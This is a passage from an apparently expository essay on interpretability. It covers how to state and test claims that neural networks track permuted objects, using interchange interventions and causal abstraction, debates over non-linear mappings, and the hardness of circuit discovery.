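For the successful networks in Li and colleagues' experiments, an accurate claim would be: "After training on lists of 100 random permutations, this 12-layer network gives the arrangement of five objects in one pass, with at least 98% accuracy, for lists of up to about 100 moves." This is much narrower than the original claim, but it specifies where the network should succeed, and anyone can test it.

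With written steps, a transformer can handle much longer inputs because each step needs only the last result and the next move, as with the running parity of a string. This method can also be far easier to learn. Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformers needed about 1,700 training examples to learn sums modulo 5 of up to 20 numbers when they wrote out the running totals after reading the list, but about two million when they had to give each total in the same pass as reading the number.

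The model still has to find the right swap in its input at each step. Long runs of identical swaps make it easy for the model to lose its place, as repeated words do when it copies text. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* therefore includes a version of the five-object task in which each swap has a 90% chance of repeating the one before. It also compares plain written steps with a format that adds markers, so that the model can find the next swap by its marker instead of its position.

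Small errors also add up over a long list, as they can in the Tower of Hanoi. A model that never corrects its mistakes would have to make no more than about one error in 50,000 steps to complete 1,024 moves correctly 98% of the time. A claim about written steps should therefore include an error rate as well as a maximum length.

Another option is to give the network a memory that it updates as it goes. In the shell game, a player watches cups change places and has to say which one hides a ball. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (2026) describes a video model whose attention layers can reuse what they computed earlier. During 300 steps of training, the model began to build on its last answer, and the number of swaps it could follow rose from about 13 to over 100. Adding memory changes the system, so this result doesn't support a claim about the same model without it.

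### Testing which method a network uses

The phrase "keeps track" suggests a method in which the model updates the arrangement after each move. A network that pairs neighbouring moves gives the same answers, but it combines moves 3 and 4 without first computing where the objects are after move 2.

An interchange intervention can distinguish these methods. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies part of its internal state from one run into the other, and compares the resulting answer with what each method predicts. Take these two lists, both starting from ABCDE:

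| List | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Final order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | swap 1 and 2 | swap 2 and 3 | swap 3 and 4 | swap 4 and 5 | BCDEA |
| Second | swap 1 and 5 | swap 2 and 4 | swap 1 and 2 | swap 3 and 4 | DEBCA |

Suppose the experimenter copies the state at the fourth position, after the first round, from the second run into the first. If the network pairs neighbours, this state holds the combined effect of moves 3 and 4, so the network should carry out the first list's moves 1 and 2 followed by the second list's moves 3 and 4, which gives CBDAE. If the network goes through the moves one at a time, the state still holds only move 4, so the network should carry out the first list's first three moves followed by the second list's last move, which gives BCADE. Neither result is the right answer to either list, so the network is unlikely to produce it by accident.

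An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's internal states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing a state has the same effect as changing the matching variable. Researchers usually report the percentage of interchange interventions that give the predicted answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly require the intermediate values in a faithful explanation to match the network's activations at each layer.

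*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) tested tracking in transformers that repeat their layers, using pairs of inputs that differed only in their early moves. Copying a single state from one run into the other made every later answer match the run it came from, in all 237 cases for every model. In the shell-game model, copying one game's memory into another halfway through switched 98% of the later answers.

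Zhang and Li used the same approach on recurrent networks that were still learning the 60 even permutations. At one stage of training, these networks distinguished where two of the five objects were but not how the other three were arranged. Two objects can occupy 20 ordered pairs of places, and each pair leaves three even arrangements, so the networks were right about a third of the time. Three directions in the internal state were enough to carry this information in four of the six networks, and the other two needed seven. When Zhang and Li copied only those directions from another run, 90.0% to 99.9% of predictions over the next 50 moves followed that run. Copying everything else left most predictions unchanged.

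The final accuracy alone wouldn't have shown that the networks were following two objects. The smaller capacity, "tracks two of the five objects", describes the networks better than "tracks all five with a 67% error rate".

### When almost any algorithm fits

Networks usually spread a variable across many neurons, so copying a few neurons may do nothing useful. Researchers therefore convert a layer's numbers to new coordinates, exchange some of those coordinates, and convert the result back. Most use linear mappings, such as rotations, for the conversion. Causal abstraction also allows nonlinear mappings, but more complicated mappings can make its requirements too easy to satisfy.

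In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any mapping is allowed, almost any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of almost any network that solves it. Their proof assumes that different inputs always lead to different internal states. Each state then identifies its input, so an arbitrary mapping can assign the state whatever value the algorithm would have at that point. The proof also assumes that every layer has states leading to each possible answer, so the mapping can convert an altered value back into a state that produces the answer the algorithm requires.

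Their experiments went further than the theorem by finding a match even in networks that couldn't do the task. In one test, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must name Juana as the recipient. With flexible non-linear mappings, the researchers matched an algorithm for this task perfectly to Pythia models with random weights. With linear mappings, the match came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

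So for the five objects, a perfect score on interchange interventions doesn't show that a network pairs neighbours, because a different algorithm might score just as well with another mapping. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement has the same problem, since someone has to decide what counts as a match between an explanation's values and a layer's activations.

The theorem still leaves room for a check against the architecture, because it assumes that the algorithm's steps fit into the order of the network's layers. A chain of 1,024 steps, each depending on the one before, doesn't fit into 12 layers under any mapping, while ten rounds of pairing might. So the number of layers can rule out a method that interchange interventions with unrestricted mappings could not rule out.

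Geiger, Harding and Icard (*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, 2025) accept the theorem but not the conclusion that causal abstraction is useless. They think even a very complicated mapping shows that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since an experimenter can use the mapping to control the network's answers. But they deny that every such mapping gives a good explanation. People want to use an explanation to predict what a network will do with inputs they haven't tried, and a mapping built around known inputs may not help. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't guarantee that a mapping will work on new inputs.

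Researchers could therefore find a mapping using lists of up to 50 moves and test whether it predicts the effect of interventions on lists of 60 to 100. If it does, the proposed method explains something about how the network handles the longer lists. If it doesn't, the mapping may only have memorised the shorter ones.

One could object that the method a network uses shouldn't depend on what people want to predict. Geiger and colleagues can answer that only the choice of the best explanation depends on this, not implementation in the minimal sense. Someone who insists that a network really uses one method rather than another would still need a further reason to prefer some mappings. This matters less for a claim about a capacity, because the claim already specifies the inputs on which its predictions have to hold.

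Even with simple mappings, finding the parts of a network that carry out a method can be hard. Pythia-160M has 144 attention heads, so there are about 2 × 10^43 sets of heads that might carry out the method, too many to test one by one. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of this search are intractable for plain feed-forward networks, in some cases even when an approximate answer would do. Some more modest searches are feasible. Researchers therefore rely on heuristics, which can miss the relevant parts. If a network gives the right arrangement on well-chosen lists, failing to find a mechanism for tracking five objects is only weak evidence that the network doesn't track them.
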